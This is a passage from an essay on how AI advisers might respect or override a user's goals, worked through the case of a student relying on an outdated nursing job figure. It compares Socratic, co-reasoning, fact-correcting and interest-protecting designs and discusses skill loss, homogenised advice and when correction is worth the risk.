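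The philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu propose a similar system, an artificial moral adviser. A user enters her own moral criteria and learns from the system what they imply. In an example that Lang quotes, a person asks for advice based on utilitarianism, the theory that one should do whatever produces the most good overall. He finds the advice so demanding that he adopts a milder view. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* objects that such advisers ignore how often people's values change and how seldom people can state them in full. The example partly answers this objection, since the user changes his mind after seeing what his principles imply. But he began with a theory he could enter into the system, and most people asking about a college course don't have one.

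### Questioning her and reasoning with her

A Socratic assistant would help Ana work out what she thinks. Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed one for moral questions. They want users to learn to reason rather than learn which actions the system approves of. In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara develops the proposal into a chatbot called SocrAI, which would question users continuously to improve their ability to form and test moral beliefs. According to *AI Moral Enhancement*, it would also supply evidence, clarify concepts, check arguments, make users aware of their limitations and advise them on carrying out their decisions.

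Lang's "co-reasoning" gives the adviser slightly more authority. The adviser and the user both have to explain themselves, and the adviser asks for more explanation when a change of values is large, sudden and unexplained. If Ana said last week that she would never give up her evenings and now says she would, the adviser would ask what had changed before it updated its view of her values. She would have to show that the new values really were hers, but she would not have to defend them, and the adviser could not veto her decision.

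This approach suits questions that only Ana can answer. An adviser can compare thousands of careers, but it needs her to tell it what happens at home and how she feels about it. Sometimes there may be no answer to predict. The philosopher Matthieu Queloz, whom Lang discusses, objects that a personalised model tries to predict something the person has to decide. Lang replies that an adviser can help a person decide without deciding for them.

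An AI system's questions can also influence a user. Lang doubts that even Socrates could have been completely neutral about values, because something must have guided his choice of questions. In an experiment by Rahman and colleagues, instructions to stay neutral did not prevent users' stated values from shifting. Lang suggests that an adviser should by default keep to plain text and factual claims, with as little bias as possible, and let users choose a more challenging style. That would reduce the influence but not remove it. Sharma and colleagues list typical replies that hand a decision back to the user, such as asking what matters most to her or saying that the choice is hers. But a system could easily add such a sentence to one-sided advice.

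Questioning also takes time, and Ana may have a deadline that night. The adviser could give her the figure and the edited application right away, then ask whether she wants to discuss the decision. A long interview would make more sense for someone who had asked what to do with her life.

### Protecting her long-term interests

All these views give great weight to what Ana wants or would want. Gabriel describes another target, namely what is objectively best for her. People often choose things that harm them, because they don't know the consequences, are addicted, or care far too much about immediate pleasure. Their preferences can also adapt to hardship. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that people with few opportunities may come to accept having little. Perhaps Ana values her evenings so much partly because nobody ever suggested that she could have a career. If so,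 an adviser that served her stated preferences would help keep her in the same situation.

Gabriel thinks people agree more about the main elements of well-being than about which goals are rational. His list includes security, education, autonomy and social relationships. In Ana's case, though, education counts in favour of the degree, relationships in favour of her evenings at home, and autonomy in favour of letting her decide. Someone has to rank these goods, and if the system ranks them against her wishes, its developer has in effect chosen her priorities.

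A narrower version avoids most of this difficulty by treating Ana's interests as a limit on what the system may do. Gabriel suggests, as a rough boundary, that AI should not act in ways that harm human interests. A system could then refuse to help someone starve herself but still help Ana with an application that would leave her 10 points worse off. A person can also ask in advance for firmer treatment. The man who diets for his blood pressure might tell an adviser on Monday to argue with him on Friday if he wants a rich meal. The adviser would then have his permission to oppose what he wants on Friday, whereas Ana has given no such permission.

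### Loss of skill

A person who leaves her planning to an adviser may become worse at it. *Limitations of Computational Morality* quotes the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who thinks AI makes it easier for people to act as if they had a special form of intelligence than to become more capable. Ana might make excellent decisions with a chatbot and be no better at making them alone. The risk seems greatest with a system that works out her informed preferences, because it does all the weighing for her. A system that only corrects facts leaves the weighing to her, but she may stop checking facts herself. Socratic questioning is meant to build skill, but it is uncertain whether it does, because the tutor that taught people to plan in a spider's web helped much less when they had to plan a road trip.

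Losing a skill is not always serious. Few people regret that they can no longer navigate by the stars. But Ana needs enough skill to notice when an adviser is unreliable, which is difficult even with practice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which participants had repeated conversations with AI advisers. Participants learned to rely more on good advisers than on bad ones only when the researchers told them the correct answers. Without that feedback, an adviser that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had always been right.

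People get little feedback on decisions like Ana's. If she stays at home, she will never find out what would have happened if she had enrolled, so she is unlikely to learn from experience whether to trust the chatbot about careers. A link to the hospital's recruitment figures would probably protect her better than a history of pleasant conversations with the chatbot.

### The same emphasis for millions of people

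A widely used model that overrates careers influences millions of people, far more than a friend with the same leaning would. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, explains how training can produce such a leaning. Developers train a model on the combined judgements of a few thousand people and release it to billions. If 60 percent of the judges prefer direct answers and 40 percent prefer careful qualifications, the model learns to be direct with everyone. Likewise, if most judges prefer advice that puts work first, the model could learn to give that advice to everyone.

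All five kinds of system could have this problem to some degree. Even one that only corrects facts has to decide which mistakes matter, and one that only edits applications may make them sound alike. The problem is worst for a system that protects people's interests according to a single list of priorities, because it would push everyone toward the same idea of a good life.

Gârbacea's remedy is to adapt models to individual users within safety limits that apply to everyone. She concedes that this could trap people in filter bubbles, entrench their present values, and make manipulation easier. Lang considers a similar worry, that a personal adviser could confine its user to her own opinions. He expects many advisers to encourage people to talk to others. A good adviser might suggest that Ana ask her parents how they feel about the evenings, since she can't learn that from a model.

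Giving everyone the same correct fact is usually harmless, but it can make the fact out of date. Suppose the hospital has 40 posts for 100 graduating students. If a popular chatbot tells thousands of people that nurses have a 40 percent chance of secure work, and 100 extra students enrol as a result, the next group's chance could fall to 20 percent. An adviser with that many users would have to allow for its own effect on the odds.

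### Does an adviser have the standing to interfere?

A chatbot that advises someone about her goals is in the position of a stranger. A stranger can tell a traveller that her train is cancelled without being rude, but he would be overstepping if he told her that she visits her parents too often. She might accept that from her sister, who knows the family and will still be there if the advice turns out badly. Whoever runs the chatbot may also have an interest in what the user decides.

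*SIGMA* (2026), a paper on training models to follow written principles, includes a principle that sets a similar limit. An assistant should point out any risks that a person may not have considered, then respect her choice, because she has to live with the consequences. Under this principle, the chatbot may tell Ana about the employment figure but not hold back her application. The principle is harder to apply to an adviser that predicts her informed preferences or one that keeps questioning her. Either adviser formally leaves the decision to her but enters parts of her life that she didn't bring up. Her permission would make a large difference, and the chatbot can ask for it.

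The chatbot's lack of standing is a weaker reason for it to stay silent. If it improves the sentence containing the old figure without mentioning that the figure is old, it helps her act on a mistake, and she could reasonably complain about that later.

### The cost of silence

If nobody corrects Ana, she will enrol and lose 10 points by her own values. If the chatbot wrongly corrects her, and the figure was 70 percent after all, she will stay at home with 30 points when she could have had 50. Suppose the correction is right with probability p and she always believes it. Speaking up then helps her on average only if:

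10 × p > 20 × (1 − p)

This requires p to be above two thirds. A chatbot that has just read the hospital's latest report easily meets that threshold, but one that vaguely recalls an old article may not. The second chatbot could tell her that the figure may be out of date and show her where to check, which would take her a few minutes and avoid most of the risk.

Ana will still be influenced if the AI system says nothing. The college will probably keep quoting 70 percent in its brochure for as long as it can, and, like the Dominican schoolboys, she may get a misleading picture of wages from the people around her. *HumanAgencyBench* also cites evidence that conversations with language models have substantially reduced conspiracy beliefs that many researchers had thought almost impossible to change, so corrections can work even when people resist them.

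That other advisers are worse is a reason to offer people a better one, but it doesn't justify everything the better one might do. A dishonest salesman isn't excused because his rivals are more dishonest. The comparison also depends on whom the chatbot replaces. It may be better than the brochure but not better than a careers teacher who has known Ana for years and would have noticed the old figure herself.

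### Which disagreements are about facts?

Better evidence would narrow some of these disputes. Supporters of restraint and supporters of factual correction may care equally about Ana's freedom but disagree about how often chatbots are right and how often companies would misuse the chance to comment. Researchers can measure both. They can also test whether months of Socratic questioning make people better planners, whether relying on a chatbot weakens their judgement, and whether users of the same model begin to make similar choices.

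Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the results. Suppose a trial showed that people whose advisers overruled them ended up healthier and richer, and were later glad they had been overruled. Someone who thinks adults are entitled to make their own mistakes could accept these results and still object. People can also agree that an adviser has made Ana's life more like everyone else's but disagree about whether that is a loss. No experiment can show whether her present values or her later ones should count for more.

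A few questions are partly empirical and partly about values. Norlin treats it as an empirical question whether ordinary people would care what their ideal advisers wanted for them, and a survey could answer it. Whether they should care is a question about values. A survey could also show how many people want a chatbot to correct mistakes they didn't ask about. If nine in ten did, that would be a good reason to make correction the default, but developers would still have to decide what to do for someone who didn't want corrections and had asked only for help with her application.
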